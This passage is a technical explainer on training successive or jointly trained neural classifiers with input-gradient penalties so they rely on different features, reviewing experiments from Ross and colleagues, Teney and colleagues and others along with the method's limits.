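| Prediction loss | 0.22–0.39 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Sparsity loss | 0.28–0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 2.06 |

The sparsity loss is a term meant to make the network depend on few genes. Model 3's sparsity loss is about seven times that of an ordinary network, which Chak and Anderson call arguably unacceptable. Its validation accuracy is also slightly below the ordinary range, but its test accuracy is typical and its prediction loss is the lowest of all. Chak and Anderson advise repeating the loop until the metrics decline noticeably, and whether model 3 meets that condition depends on the metric. They trained only one network at each position in the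 sequence, so the small differences in accuracy may be chance. The jump in sparsity loss is much harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that the third network needed more genes to predict as well.

A stopping rule is easier to choose when the sequence of models serves a further purpose. In *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017) wanted to outline whole objects in photographs using only labels such as "dog". An ordinary classifier tends to respond to a small, distinctive part of the object, such as the head. They trained a classifier, made a heatmap of the regions it used, and erased the regions with the top 20% of the heatmap's values by filling them with the average colour of the training images. Then they retrained, so that the next classifier had to rely on other parts, such as the body. The erased regions together made up the outline.

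The final training loss was about 0.05 on the intact photographs, then 0.08, 0.1 and 0.15 over the next three rounds, with no clear place to stop. Wei and colleagues also measured how well a second network, trained on the outlines, could trace objects in new photographs. On a scale from 0 to 100, its overlap with the true outlines was 44.9 with regions from one round, 49.5 with two, 50.9 with three and 48.8 with four. They kept three rounds. By the fourth, so little of some objects remained that the classifier was relying on their surroundings.

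If the loop erases features instead of penalising them, the classifier must use the background or fail once the object is gone, so a late model may rely on a new but poor rule. Penalties leave the old features in the input. When the penalty mask is full, the model can start using those features again, so a late model may rely on a good rule that an earlier model already used.

### What the sequence depends on

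In the two-feature example, the sequence of models depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.2 or less, the loop marks both features after round one, so the second model is the blend with weights (0.083, 0.080), and the model that relies on $x_2$ never appears. In a larger dataset, a very high cutoff marks too few features. If a rule uses 16 pixels and the loop marks only two of them, the next model can use the other 14, and several rounds may pass before the rule changes.

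The penalty strength matters just as much. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the second model has weights (0.63, 0.25). It still relies mostly on $x_1$, so the loop marks nothing new and every later model is the same. The attributions have stopped changing even though there is another rule to find. This happens for any $\lambda$ below about 0.24. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the weights are (0.45, 0.36), close enough to each other that the loop marks $x_2$ before any model has relied mainly on it. The mask is then full, and the loop has again skipped the second rule.

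Raising $\lambda$ when the attributions stop changing guards against this, but makes the results harder to interpret. On their tiny coloured images, Ross and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 1000 for the second model and a million for the third, and they warn that the third model's accuracy may be misleading because the penalty was so high. In the two-feature example, a $\lambda$ of 1000 in round three shrinks both weights to about 0.001 and raises the squared error almost to 1, the error of a model that always outputs zero. The output would still have the correct sign 88% of the time. A real network trained under such a penalty may get the sign right less often, since its useful outputs could be smaller than the errors left by imperfect training.

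The strength of the penalty can also change between rounds when $\lambda$ is fixed, because the penalty sums over more entries as the mask grows. The advice to keep the penalty and the cross-entropy about the same size therefore applies to each round separately.

The units of the features also affect which ones the loop marks, at least for tabular data. If someone recorded the first instrument's readings in units a tenth the size, the numbers would be ten times larger and the weight on $x_1$ in round one would drop from 0.77 to 0.077. The model would make the same predictions, but the loop would mark $x_2$ first. Rescaling all features to the same variance before training removes this dependence on units.

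The first model determines the order in which the rules appear. If it had relied on $x_2$, the second would have had weights (0.90, 0.01), giving the same two rules in reverse. A linear model trained on squared error has only one best solution, so here the first model is always the one in the table. With neural networks, the first model can vary. Chak and Anderson began their sequence with a network from an earlier run with different settings, which they call an oversight, and a different first network might have led to other gene lists. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) note in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* that the sequence ends after one iteration if the first model is already sensitive to every feature.

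Even with good settings and a good start, the union can hide a rule that shares a feature with one already found. Suppose genes A and C together predict a disease, and genes B and C predict it equally well. If the first model uses A and C, the loop marks both, and the second rule is no longer available because it needs C.

Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, tested an older version of the loop, which deletes the genes each model used. They simulated data with 72 equally good sets of predictors, none containing a redundant variable. The deleting loop found only one set, because every other set shared a variable with it. Their own algorithm, TIE*, deletes different subsets of the variables and keeps any new set that predicts as well as the first. It found all 72. Under a penalty, a network might still use a shared variable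 if the second rule that needed it were good enough, but a large $\lambda$ would have much the same effect as deletion. Trying subsets with a neural network would require a separate training run for each.

In 2017, Ross and colleagues wrote that once the loop meets a stopping signal, it has spanned the space of possible models. In his thesis a year later, Ross changed this to "may have spanned" and added that one can construct simple cases where the loop misses models. Both versions treat the number of models found as a rough measure of how redundant the dataset is. Chak and Anderson suggest using how quickly performance declines as a similar measure, though they have not tested the idea. The number of models found also depends on the cutoff. In the two-feature example, the loop finds two rules with a cutoff of 0.67 and one with a cutoff of 0.2, from the same data.

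## What the first sequences contained

Ross and colleagues tested the loop on four datasets. They explained in their conference talk that they used or built datasets they knew several rules could classify. The results are therefore evidence of whether the loop can find a second rule where one exists, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary data contains one.

They used the same small network throughout, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. For 784-pixel images of digits, it has about 41,000 parameters. On three of the datasets, they first supplied the mask themselves to see what the penalty does when someone already knows which features to mark.

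### Coloured squares with two planted rules

The images in Toy Color are 5 × 5 pixels, and each pixel has one of four colours. In the first class, the four corner pixels all match and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differ from one another. In the second class, at least two corners differ and at least two of those top pixels match. The other 18 pixels are irrelevant, and a network can classify every image using only the corners or only those three top pixels.

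Without a penalty, the network used the corners at every random restart. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, whereas four corners can match in only four. The corner rule may also be easier to learn because a network that has learned only part of it already predicts fairly well. If the classes are the same size and the colours are otherwise random, checking whether two particular corners match gives 88% accuracy, while checking whether two particular top pixels differ gives only 70%.

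When Ross and colleagues marked the corners, the network switched to the top row. The switch required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, though 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. To track the switch, they counted where the largest gradients fell on 1,000 test images. Nearly all of these gradients were in the corners or the top middle at every stage, even while the network was using both rules.

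The choice of mask also changed how much data the network needed. When the mask marked every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Marking only the corners lowered accuracy unless the training set was large enough, which would make sense if the top-row rule is harder to learn.

The loop found the same two rules without a supplied mask. Its first model used the corners and its second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and did no better than guessing, although its very strong penalty may explain that. Ross and colleagues consider it more important that the attributions had stopped changing.

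This is the cleanest result of the four, because the dataset's designers knew that it contained exactly two rules. But the evidence that the second model ignores the corners comes from its gradients, which can be near zero even if swapping colours changes the prediction, as with the dark and light patches. Scrambling the corners of the test images would have checked this directly, but Ross and colleagues don't report doing so.

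### Flowers attached to tumours

Iris-Cancer joins two well-known datasets. Each of its 100 rows contains four measurements of an iris flower and 30 of a breast tumour, and each type of flower always appears with its own type of tumour. Either set of measurements can therefore predict the label. Ross and colleagues treated the flower measurements as the shortcut.

The network averaged 92% test accuracy over 350 random splits of the data. When Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test set, accuracy fell to 81% and varied more between splits. Each test set held about 33 of the 100 rows, so the drop amounts to fewer than four rows per split, which is why the many repetitions matter. Guessing would give about 50%, so the 81% suggests that the first model was already using the tumour measurements as well as the flower measurements.

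When the model was trained with a supplied mask over the flower measurements, its accuracy was almost identical with and without them in the test set. This is better evidence of a change in reliance than smaller gradients would be, because the test removes the features themselves. The test also helps compare explanation methods. Without the mask, accuracy fell when the flower measurements were removed, so the model had been using them. Input gradients identified them as important, but LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement.

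The loop reduced the network's dependence on the flower measurements, although no one had marked them as features to avoid. Over 50 trials, the first model had high training accuracy and low test accuracy, presumably on the test set without flowers. Later models had smaller gradients on the flower measurements, lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy. Ross and colleagues plotted these accuracies but didn't list the values, so the size of the improvement is known only approximately.

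A developer with no shifted test set would have seen only that training accuracy fell. If they had stopped there, they would have kept the model that performed worst on tumours without flowers.

### Digits with a grey swatch

Decoy MNIST starts from a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which the network reached 96% test accuracy. Ross and colleagues added a 4×4-pixel grey square to a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images, the square's brightness was $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so a 0 had a white square and a 9 had a very dark one. In the test images, the brightness was random.

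Training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but test accuracy was only 55%. Guessing would give 10%, so the network must have been using the digits to some extent. Ross and colleagues say this happened because the swatch rule is not especially simple and the digits are not especially complex. With a supplied mask over the swatches, the network was as accurate as it had been on ordinary digits.

Other researchers, including Rieger and colleagues and the developers of R4, have repeated the supplied-mask experiment. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version with a swatch in each corner. A network trained on digits without swatches reached 98.7% accuracy, while one trained with them reached 72.5%. After further training with masks on 189 images, 0.4% of the training data, the second network came within 1.7 percentage points of the first. These experiments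 support the penalty, but none tests whether the loop can find the swatches by itself.

In the 2017 experiment, one penalised round was enough to recover the accuracy on ordinary digits. The swatch was easy to mask because it covers only 16 pixels, and the usual cutoff typically marks at least that many in one round. If the first model's largest gradients fell mostly on the swatch, the automatic mask would have been close to the one an annotator would draw. A shortcut spread over half the image would probably have taken more rounds.

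Accuracy fell very slowly in later rounds, which Ross and colleagues put down to redundancy in the digits. Redundancy probably played a part, but neighbouring pixels on a pen stroke carry almost the same information. A model can move its largest gradients from one pixel to the next and still recognise the digit in essentially the same way, so ten accurate models would not amount to ten different rules.

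The gradients also became more even and easier to interpret over the rounds. In many cases, brightening pixels along a digit's distinctive strokes raised the predicted probability of that digit, and filling in unrelated dark areas lowered it. By the last round, however, some predictions had begun to depend on the swatches again, and Ross and colleagues do not explain why.

A mask that had grown too wide could explain it, as it did in the two-feature example. The swatches stay marked once the loop has found them, but each round also marks more of the digit, so the penalty favours the digit over the swatch less and less. The swatch is still an excellent predictor in the training data. Ross notes in his thesis that models trained after the mask has filled up are no longer diverse.

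The swatches become attractive again once the mask covers most of the useful strokes, even if the mask is not full. The mask's growth may also speed up, because when gradients are more even, more of them exceed two-thirds of the largest one and the loop marks more pixels at once.

Another possible explanation is that the first mask missed the swatch on some images, leaving later models free to use it there without a penalty. Ross and colleagues don't report how full the mask was at each round or whether the returning swatches were marked. Either measurement would help distinguish the two explanations. They also found that results became more erratic when the penalty was a few orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy, so the settings may also have contributed.

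### Newsgroup posts about religion

The fourth dataset has no planted rule. It contains posts from two online discussion groups in the 20 Newsgroups collection, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The network received 5,000 numbers for each post, each weighting a word by how often it appeared in the post and how rare it was elsewhere. The network's accuracy started at 94%.

Some of the first model's reasons were expected, such as counting "church" and "service" towards Christianity. Others were odd, such as counting the number "13" towards Christianity and "edu", a common ending of email addresses, towards atheism. A person might mark "edu" as a shortcut, but Ross and colleagues did not supply a mask for this dataset.

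As the loop proceeded, the most important words changed but mostly remained intuitive. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, while test accuracy was unstable. With 5,000 features, there are many ways to fit the training posts, and some probably depend on words that happened to be more common in one group's sample. A model that relied on such words would meet the loop's criteria of high training accuracy and different attributions, but would not generalize to new posts.

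The input gradients also covered words that a post did not contain but that would change the prediction if added. A mask built from these gradients can therefore mark absent words, so the marked words are not necessarily the ones the model used to classify that post.

Nobody knows how many good rules these posts support, so we can't tell whether the loop missed any. The same is true of the digits once the swatch is ruled out. Ross and colleagues suggest that accuracy stays high across their examples because real data is often highly redundant. That is plausible, but two of the three datasets they call real-world had a second rule added by hand, and test accuracy was unstable on the third.

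### A later test on Wi-Fi signals

Researchers have reused the penalty much more often than the loop. An exception is *Next2You* (Fomichev, Abanto-Leon and colleagues, 2021), a system that checks whether two devices are in the same room or car, as a device might do before granting another one access. It uses how the surroundings distort a Wi-Fi signal. For each narrow frequency band in the channel, it records the signal's magnitude and its phase (the wave's position in its cycle), which gives 112 features per measurement at 2.4 GHz and 484 at 5 GHz.

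Fomichev and colleagues collected more than 95 hours of data in an office, a flat, a house, parked cars and moving cars. They kept the cutoff of 0.67 and the penalty strength of 1000 from the 2017 paper, but combined the marks from all the training examples and penalised features with a relative importance above 10%. They repeated this until the area under the ROC curve on the test data fell below 0.85.

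The loop produced several high-scoring models that relied on different features. The stopping rule partly guarantees this, since it ends the sequence once the score is low. Fomichev and colleagues also shuffled the measurements before dividing them into training and test sets, so both sets contained signals from the same phones in the same places. A network could have scored well by learning those positions.

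Fomichev and colleagues ran a check on the loop's findings that the 2017 experiments on posts and digits lacked. Their first models relied on magnitude in every setting. When the loop penalised magnitude, the models for parked and moving cars began to use phase, but those for the other places did not. Fomichev and colleagues then trained separate networks on phase alone and found that the loop's models had turned to phase only where it could predict the label. The phase-only networks scored above 0.8 on the 2.4 GHz band and above 0.9 on the 5 GHz band in the cars, but around 0.5, which is chance, in more complex settings such as the flat.

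Fomichev and colleagues also tested the models against an attacker who trains a network on signals from elsewhere, such as a similar car. A single network trained this way could predict the system's decisions with a score between 0.8 and 0.9. The loop's penalised models scored 12 to 25 percentage points worse on the attacker's data than on the legitimate data, and their scores fell faster as the loop penalised more features. They therefore propose combining several of the models by majority vote.

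With the flowers and swatches, by contrast, later models did better under changed conditions because they moved away from a planted shortcut that the first model depended on heavily. With the Wi-Fi signals, the features that the first model relied on seem to have carried over to new places better than the alternatives, so a later model in the sequence is not necessarily more general.

The loop did not help against an attacker who transmitted at ten times the usual power. When the training data contained no high-power signals from outside the room, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.82 on the 2.4 GHz band and from 1.00 to 0.88 on the 5 GHz band, and penalised models did no better. Fomichev and colleagues concluded that the network had too few cues to tell the devices apart. Adding 10% of the high-power examples to the training data raised the scores to 0.93 and 0.99.

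## When the sequence stops too early, and training the models together

The loop works only if the first model ignores some useful features. On the coloured squares, the first network used the corners and ignored the top row, so there was another rule left to find. If the first model uses every feature, the loop marks them all after one round and the second model trains under a full mask.

The two-instrument example shows this when both instruments are equally good. Suppose the noise has variance 0.1 in both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The equations for the first model become

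$$1.1\,w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + 1.1\,w_2 = 1,$$

and both weights are 0.48. The two gradients are equal, so any cutoff marks both features. With $\lambda = 10$, the second model has weights of 0.08 and 0.08, which is the first model again with a smaller output. Every later model is the same.

Two other good models exist, but the loop never produces either. One uses only the first instrument, with a weight of 0.91, and the other uses only the second. Each has a squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.05 for the blend, and gets the sign of $y$ right on 90% of examples instead of 93%. Someone who expects one of the instruments to break would want one of these models.

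This can happen even when the instruments aren't equally noisy. The two weights are inversely proportional to the noise variances, so with a cutoff of 0.67, the loop fills the mask in the first round whenever the larger variance is less than about 1.5 times the smaller.

In a classification example from Ross's thesis, one class lies in the first quadrant of a plane, where both coordinates are positive, and the other lies in the third, where both are negative. A vertical or a horizontal boundary would separate the classes perfectly, so either coordinate is enough by itself. But the network learned a diagonal boundary with large gradients on both coordinates at every point, so the mask covered both coordinates after the first network. Other random seeds tended to give the same kind of boundary.

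Training probably favors the diagonal boundary because it leaves a wider margin between the points and the boundary. The point (3, 0), at the edge of the first quadrant, lies on the horizontal boundary but about two units from the diagonal one. Cross-entropy rewards confident predictions, which are easier to make for points far from the boundary.

A full mask also meets one of the loop's stopping criteria, because the attributions no longer change. A developer could then easily conclude that the data supports only one rule. Ross weakened the 2017 claim about spanning the space of possible models because of cases like this.

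The networks that Shah and colleagues trained used only the simplest feature, but here the two coordinates are equally simple. So the loop works best when one rule is much easier to learn than the others, and can fail when several are about equally easy.

### Why the first model has to change too

The trouble may come from marking whole features, in which case penalising directions in the input space might solve it. Morwani and colleagues propose a method of this kind called OrthoP. They train one model, remove from the data the directions it depends on, and train a second model on what remains. They prove that the two models use different features on a class of idealised datasets, and they found that on practical datasets the pair was more diverse than two independently trained networks.

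OrthoP would still fail on the quadrants. The first model depends on $x + y$, and removing that direction leaves only $x - y$. If the points are spread evenly, $x - y$ is positive equally often in both classes, so the second model can do no better than chance. Any method that keeps the first model fixed and looks for another at right angles to it fails for the same reason. The first model has to stop using one of its features for both models to be good here.

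Simultaneous training makes this possible. Ross proposed it in an appendix to his thesis, and Ross and colleagues developed it in their 2018 paper on diverse rules. They train $M$ models at once with the loss

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(f_m) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{a<b} \cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_a(x),\, \nabla_x f_b(x)\big),$$

averaged over the training examples. The first term is the usual prediction error of each model. The second compares the input gradients of every pair of models through the cosine of the angle between them,

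$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Squaring it makes the penalty smallest at right angles. Unlike the penalty in the loop, this one ignores the length of the gradients, so a model can't reduce it just by becoming less sensitive to everything.

On the two equally good instruments, the loss has the desired effect if $\lambda$ is large enough to force the gradients to right angles. The sum of the two squared errors is then smallest, at 0.18, when one model uses only $x_1$ and the other uses only $x_2$. If one model kept the blend, the other would have to use $x_1 - x_2$, which is pure noise, and the sum would be 1.05. The models need different starting weights, because identical models would receive identical updates and never separate. On the quadrants, Ross obtained the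 two models he wanted, with perpendicular boundaries.

Models with orthogonal gradients do not always use separate features. With the original noise variances of 0.1 and 0.5, the best orthogonal pair is tilted about seven degrees from the feature axes, so the model that mainly uses $x_1$ also gives $x_2$ a weight of the opposite sign, about 12% as large. This flexibility also helps the method find two rules that both use every feature, such as $x + y$ and $x - y$, which a mask that marks whole features can't separate.

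### What orthogonal gradients guarantee

In their 2018 paper, Ross and colleagues justify the penalty with an argument about random changes to the input. They consider only very small changes around each point because the most natural definition of independent rules, that their outputs are statistically independent over the whole input space, depends on the shape of that space. For example, $x + y$ and $x - y$ are dependent over an upright square, since $x + y$ can be near its maximum only if $x - y$ is near zero, but they are independent over a square turned by 45 degrees.

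Let $\delta$ be a random change to the input $x$ whose components are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is small, each model is close to linear over the range of the change. Writing $g_a$ and $g_b$ for the two input gradients,

$$f_a(x + \delta) \approx f_a(x) + g_a \cdot \delta, \qquad f_b(x + \delta) \approx f_b(x) + g_b \cdot \delta.$$

The output changes $g_a \cdot \delta$ and $g_b \cdot \delta$ have variances $\sigma^2\|g_a\|^2$ and $\sigma^2\|g_b\|^2$. Their covariance is $\sigma^2\, g_a \cdot g_b$, because the components of $\delta$ are independent. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives the correlation, $\cos(g_a, g_b)$. Because the two changes are jointly normal, they are independent if their correlation is zero. So the models respond independently to tiny random changes exactly when their input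 gradients are orthogonal. Two models with this property at every input are locally independent.

For gradients that are not quite orthogonal, one can calculate how much the change in one output reveals about the change in the other. This is their mutual information,

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(1 - \cos^2(g_a, g_b)\big).$$

A cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) gives a mutual information of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.75 = 0.14$ nats, or about 0.2 bits. A cosine of 0.9 gives 0.83 nats, and the value grows without limit as the gradients line up. The squared cosine used in training increases with the mutual information but never exceeds 1, so the penalty does not dominate the rest of the loss when two models start with nearly parallel gradients.

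The guarantee covers only tiny changes to the input, and training enforces it only at the training examples. Two models can be locally independent on every training photograph and still both change their predictions when someone replaces the whole sky.

Ross and colleagues use the gradient of the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, instead of the gradient of the probability $p$. The two point in the same direction, but the gradient of the log-odds doesn't shrink towards zero when the model is confident. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 throughout. The developer has to choose the number of models, $M$, in advance, and it can't exceed the number of features, because a space with $D$ dimensions has only $D$ mutually orthogonal directions. This limit matters little for an image with 784 pixels. They found that when $M$ was too high, some of the models had low training accuracy while the gradients stayed different,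 so the developer can treat low training accuracy as a sign to stop adding models.

### Tests with known rules

The 2018 experiments use data built to contain a known number of rules, each of which fits the training labels perfectly. The rules disagree on the test data, so a model's accuracy there shows which rule it learned.

The smallest experiments have two features, $x$ and $y$, and two rules, each based on the sign of a function of those features. The training set contains only points where the two signs agree. In the first dataset, the functions are $x$ and $y$. In the second, they are the same pair rotated by 60 degrees, so both rules use both features. In the third, they are the curved functions $2xy$ and $x^2 - y^2$, whose gradients are orthogonal at every point. Ordinary networks learned a blend of the two rules each time, while simultaneous training recovered both fairly well.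 The loop failed even on the first dataset because the first network gave weight to both features everywhere.

A larger dataset has eight features and four rules, each using its own pair of features. Ordinary networks again blended the rules, and so did simpler models that people often choose because they are easy to interpret. Logistic regression was 99% accurate on the training data but only 49% to 75% on the four single-rule tests. A decision tree scored 100% in training and 54% to 77% on the tests. Four networks trained together each learned a function very close to one of the true rules.

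These results suggest that the method could also make models easier to understand by separating their rules. A model that blends four rules is harder to understand than four models with one rule each, even if each weight in the blend is easy to read. Ross and colleagues did not test whether people find the separate models easier to understand, and they list that as future work.

Their third test uses dSprites, a collection of 64 × 64 images of simple shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. They labelled only images in which the size, horizontal position and vertical position were all above their medians or all below, so any one of the three predicts the label. The classifiers received a short list of numbers for each image rather than raw pixels. These numbers came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. The autoencoder had trained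 on the full collection, including images where some of the three properties were above their medians and others below.

Training the models simultaneously separated the two position rules almost perfectly. The third model predicted size much better than an ordinary network did, but it was less accurate than the position models and made some mistakes even on the training set. The autoencoder had mixed size with position in its list of numbers, and the penalty apparently reduced the third model's accuracy by keeping it different from the other two.

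### Satisfying the penalty without a second rule

Ross and colleagues used the autoencoder because convolutional networks, a standard kind of image model, made their gradients orthogonal without learning different rules when trained directly on handwritten digits.

The trick relies on pixels that never change, which the paper calls "slack" features. In a set of centred digits, the corner pixels are black in every image. A network can have an enormous gradient on a corner pixel without changing its predictions on these images, because the pixel's contribution is constant and the network can cancel it elsewhere. Suppose two networks have the same gradient, of length 1, over the pixels that matter. One adds a slope of 10 on the top-left pixel, and the other adds the same slope on the top-right pixel. The cosine between their gradients falls from 1 to $1/101$, and the penalty falls to about 0.0001.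 The two networks still give the same prediction for every digit in the dataset.

The other false solution is for the models to divide the pixels between them. If one model uses the black squares of an imaginary chessboard laid over the image and the other uses the white, their gradients never overlap. But both still recognise the digit by its shape, since neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. The loop has a similar weakness, because successive models can use different parts of the same pen stroke while following the same rule.

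Both problems arise because natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers call this part the data manifold. A random change to every pixel almost always produces an image off the manifold, one that no camera would take, so independence with respect to such changes means little. A developer wants the models to respond independently to changes that could really occur, such as a different background.

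### Collages with four rules

Teney and colleagues developed nearly the same method and found the papers on local independence only after writing up their own work. They first trained models in sequence and built the simultaneous version as a baseline. To their surprise, the baseline worked better, and despite much effort they could not get the sequential version to match it. On images made of several parts, each new model in the sequence switched to another pixel of the handwritten digit and never to a different part of the image. They also report that the researchers who developed the 2017 loop told them privately that "sequential training doesn't work in most cases". This evidence is informal, but both groups had good reason to want sequential training to work.

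Their penalty uses the dot product of two models' gradients instead of the squared cosine:

$$\sum_{i} L(g_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_{k} \nabla_h g_i(h_k) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h_k).$$

Here $h_k$ is what the classifiers receive for training example $k$, either the pixels or the output of a pretrained network, and each gradient is for the top-scoring class. Cosines and several more elaborate measures worked no better than the dot product. However, smaller gradients bring the dot product closer to zero, so some of its benefit could come from making the models less sensitive overall. It also keeps falling once it is negative, so the penalty is lowest for gradients that point in opposite directions, rather than for orthogonal ones.

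The main test uses collages with four blocks. One block shows a handwritten 0 or 1 (from MNIST), one a house number 0 or 1 (SVHN), one a pullover or a coat (Fashion-MNIST), and one a car or a truck (CIFAR-10). In the training set, all four blocks agree with the label. In each of the four test sets, only one block still predicts the label, and the other three are random. The classifiers are tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 units.

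The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test set. The upper bounds come from networks trained on collages in which only that block predicted the label.

| Models | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Clothes | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 trained separately | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 trained together | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
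| 32 trained together | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 trained together | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

In each of five repetitions, all 32 ordinary models used only the handwritten digit. With the penalty, every collection of 32 contained models that used each of the other blocks. The best of them achieved about 80% of the possible gain over guessing (50% accuracy) on house numbers, 70% on clothes and 59% on vehicles. The penalty reduced accuracy on the handwritten digits by about four percentage points.

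Apart from the upper bounds, each figure in the table is the score of the best model, chosen by its score on the same test set. Choosing this way has little effect on the figures, because each test set has 10,240 collages and the best of 32 models guessing at random would score about 51%. But the table only shows what the collection contains, and someone without those test sets would need other information to find the right model.

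The collages also give better evidence of what a model relies on than gradients alone would, because the test sets scramble the blocks themselves. The model that scored best on house numbers was close to chance on the handwritten digits and the vehicles. The model that scored best on vehicles also relied slightly on the clothes, scoring 56.1% on them.

Penalising the size of each model's gradients without comparing models, which is roughly what the loop does once its mask is full, left accuracy on the other three blocks at chance. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training, raised it to at most 55%. So the gain on the collages came from comparing the models with each other, not from smaller gradients.

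### Photographs and drawings

The results on more realistic images are much weaker. BAR (Biased Activity Recognition) contains photographs of six activities. Each activity appears in a typical place in the training set and a different place in the test set. Climbers, for example, are on rock in the training photographs and on ice in the test photographs. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Teney and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, holding out each style in turn.

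In both cases, they trained collections of 64 small classifiers on features from a frozen pretrained image network. "Ensemble" in the table means the sum of all 64 models' scores.

| Test | Trained separately | Trained together | Best model picked on the test set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, average model | 62.0 | 64.4 | No |
| BAR, ensemble | 63.1 | 66.1 | No |
| BAR, best model | 64.9 | 67.1 | Yes |
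| PACS, average model | 82.0 | 82.9 | No |
| PACS, ensemble | 82.0 | 82.5 | No |
| PACS, best model | 82.9 | 84.2 | Yes |

The results in the rows marked "No" still depend partly on the test data. On BAR, Teney and colleagues chose the penalty strength by its accuracy on the test set because they found no other reliable way to choose it. They did the same for the other methods they tried, so the comparison between methods is fair, but all of the scores are somewhat optimistic. On PACS, they used test accuracy to decide when to stop training the network that supplied the features.

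On BAR, penalising only the size of the gradients gave a best model with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.1% from simultaneous training. The ensemble reached 64.5% with that penalty and 66.1% with simultaneous training. Smaller gradients could therefore explain most of the gain in the best model, but not in the ensemble. Teney and colleagues warn that the higher average on BAR is specific to that dataset, where more complex rules happen to generalise better. On other data, a more diverse collection could have a lower average.

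The most convincing result on real images comes from a second dataset, VLCS. Teney and colleagues took the models that did best on the art paintings in PACS and used them to find horses and people in VLCS photographs. The best separately trained model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.75, and the best simultaneously trained model had 0.80. They chose the models using PACS test images but none from VLCS, so the improvement isn't simply the result of choosing models that happened to score well on the VLCS images. Penalising only the size of the gradients gave 0.74, no better than ordinary training. This is a single comparison, and it covers only two kinds of object.

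Teney and colleagues ran everything on one laptop. Their models shared a network and differed only in the small classifiers at the end, and they did not try to train whole image networks this way. If the shared network has already discarded some feature of the photograph, no classifier on top of it can use that feature, however strong the penalty. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reuses the method in a simpler form, training 24 linear classifiers at a time on features from a fixed network. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights, so the penalty only has to push those lists apart.

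Some evidence comes from larger tasks, though it concerns other measures of diversity. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks together to differ in which examples they represent as similar. For image classification, this produced clearly more useful features on shifted data than training the same number of networks independently. For language models, no version of this method outperformed independent training, nor did three other methods that act on the models' outputs. None of these methods penalises input gradients, so that approach remains untested on these tasks. But the results give little reason to expect methods that work on collages to work on text.

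### Independent factors can have overlapping gradients

Even if the penalty makes the models' gradients orthogonal at every training image, the models may still not use different underlying factors, as Xu, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*. They treat an image as generated from hidden factors, such as an object and a background, that are independent of each other once the label is known. Ideally, one classifier would use only the first factor and another only the second, but whether their input gradients are orthogonal depends on how the factors combine to produce the pixels.

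A stripped-down version of their counterexample has one number for each factor. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the factors, each with mean 1 for one class, mean −1 for the other, and variance 1. The classifier sees only the features

$$X_1 = Z_1 - Z_2, \qquad X_2 = Z_2.$$

A classifier that uses only the first factor has to compute $Z_1 = X_1 + X_2$, so its gradient points along (1, 1). A classifier that uses only the second factor uses $X_2$ directly, so its gradient points along (0, 1). The gradients are 45 degrees apart and their squared cosine is 0.5, so the penalty treats these two ideal classifiers as quite similar.

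If we keep the first classifier fixed and require the second's gradient to be exactly orthogonal to the first's, the second has to use $X_2 - X_1$, which equals $2Z_2 - Z_1$. This mixture of both factors is right only 67% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses $Z_2$ alone. The penalty has made the second model less accurate and made it depend on $Z_1$, the factor it was supposed to avoid.

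Xu and colleagues also prove that the penalty can even be lower for a second model that reuses the first model's factor than for an equally accurate one that uses a new factor. In their numerical example, the first model relies on the first factor, which has three components, and the second factor has two. If the second model uses only the second factor, as intended, the cosine between its gradient and the first model's is 0.25. If it instead uses two components of the first factor, it is just as accurate, but its gradient is exactly orthogonal to the first model's, so it receives a lower penalty.

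Even a change of units can have a similar effect. Two models might have gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. If someone records the second feature in units a tenth the size, the gradients become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. The models make the same predictions as before, but they now count as nearly identical. Scaling every feature to the same variance removes the effect of units, but it does not undo a mixture like $Z_1 - Z_2$.

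These examples hold the first model fixed, while simultaneous training lets both models change. Simultaneous training solved the quadrant problem but not this one, because the pair with the factors properly separated still has a penalty of 0.5 per example, while a mixed pair may have none. Orthogonal gradients therefore can't prove that two models rely on different things in the world, though this objection doesn't show that the method usually fails.

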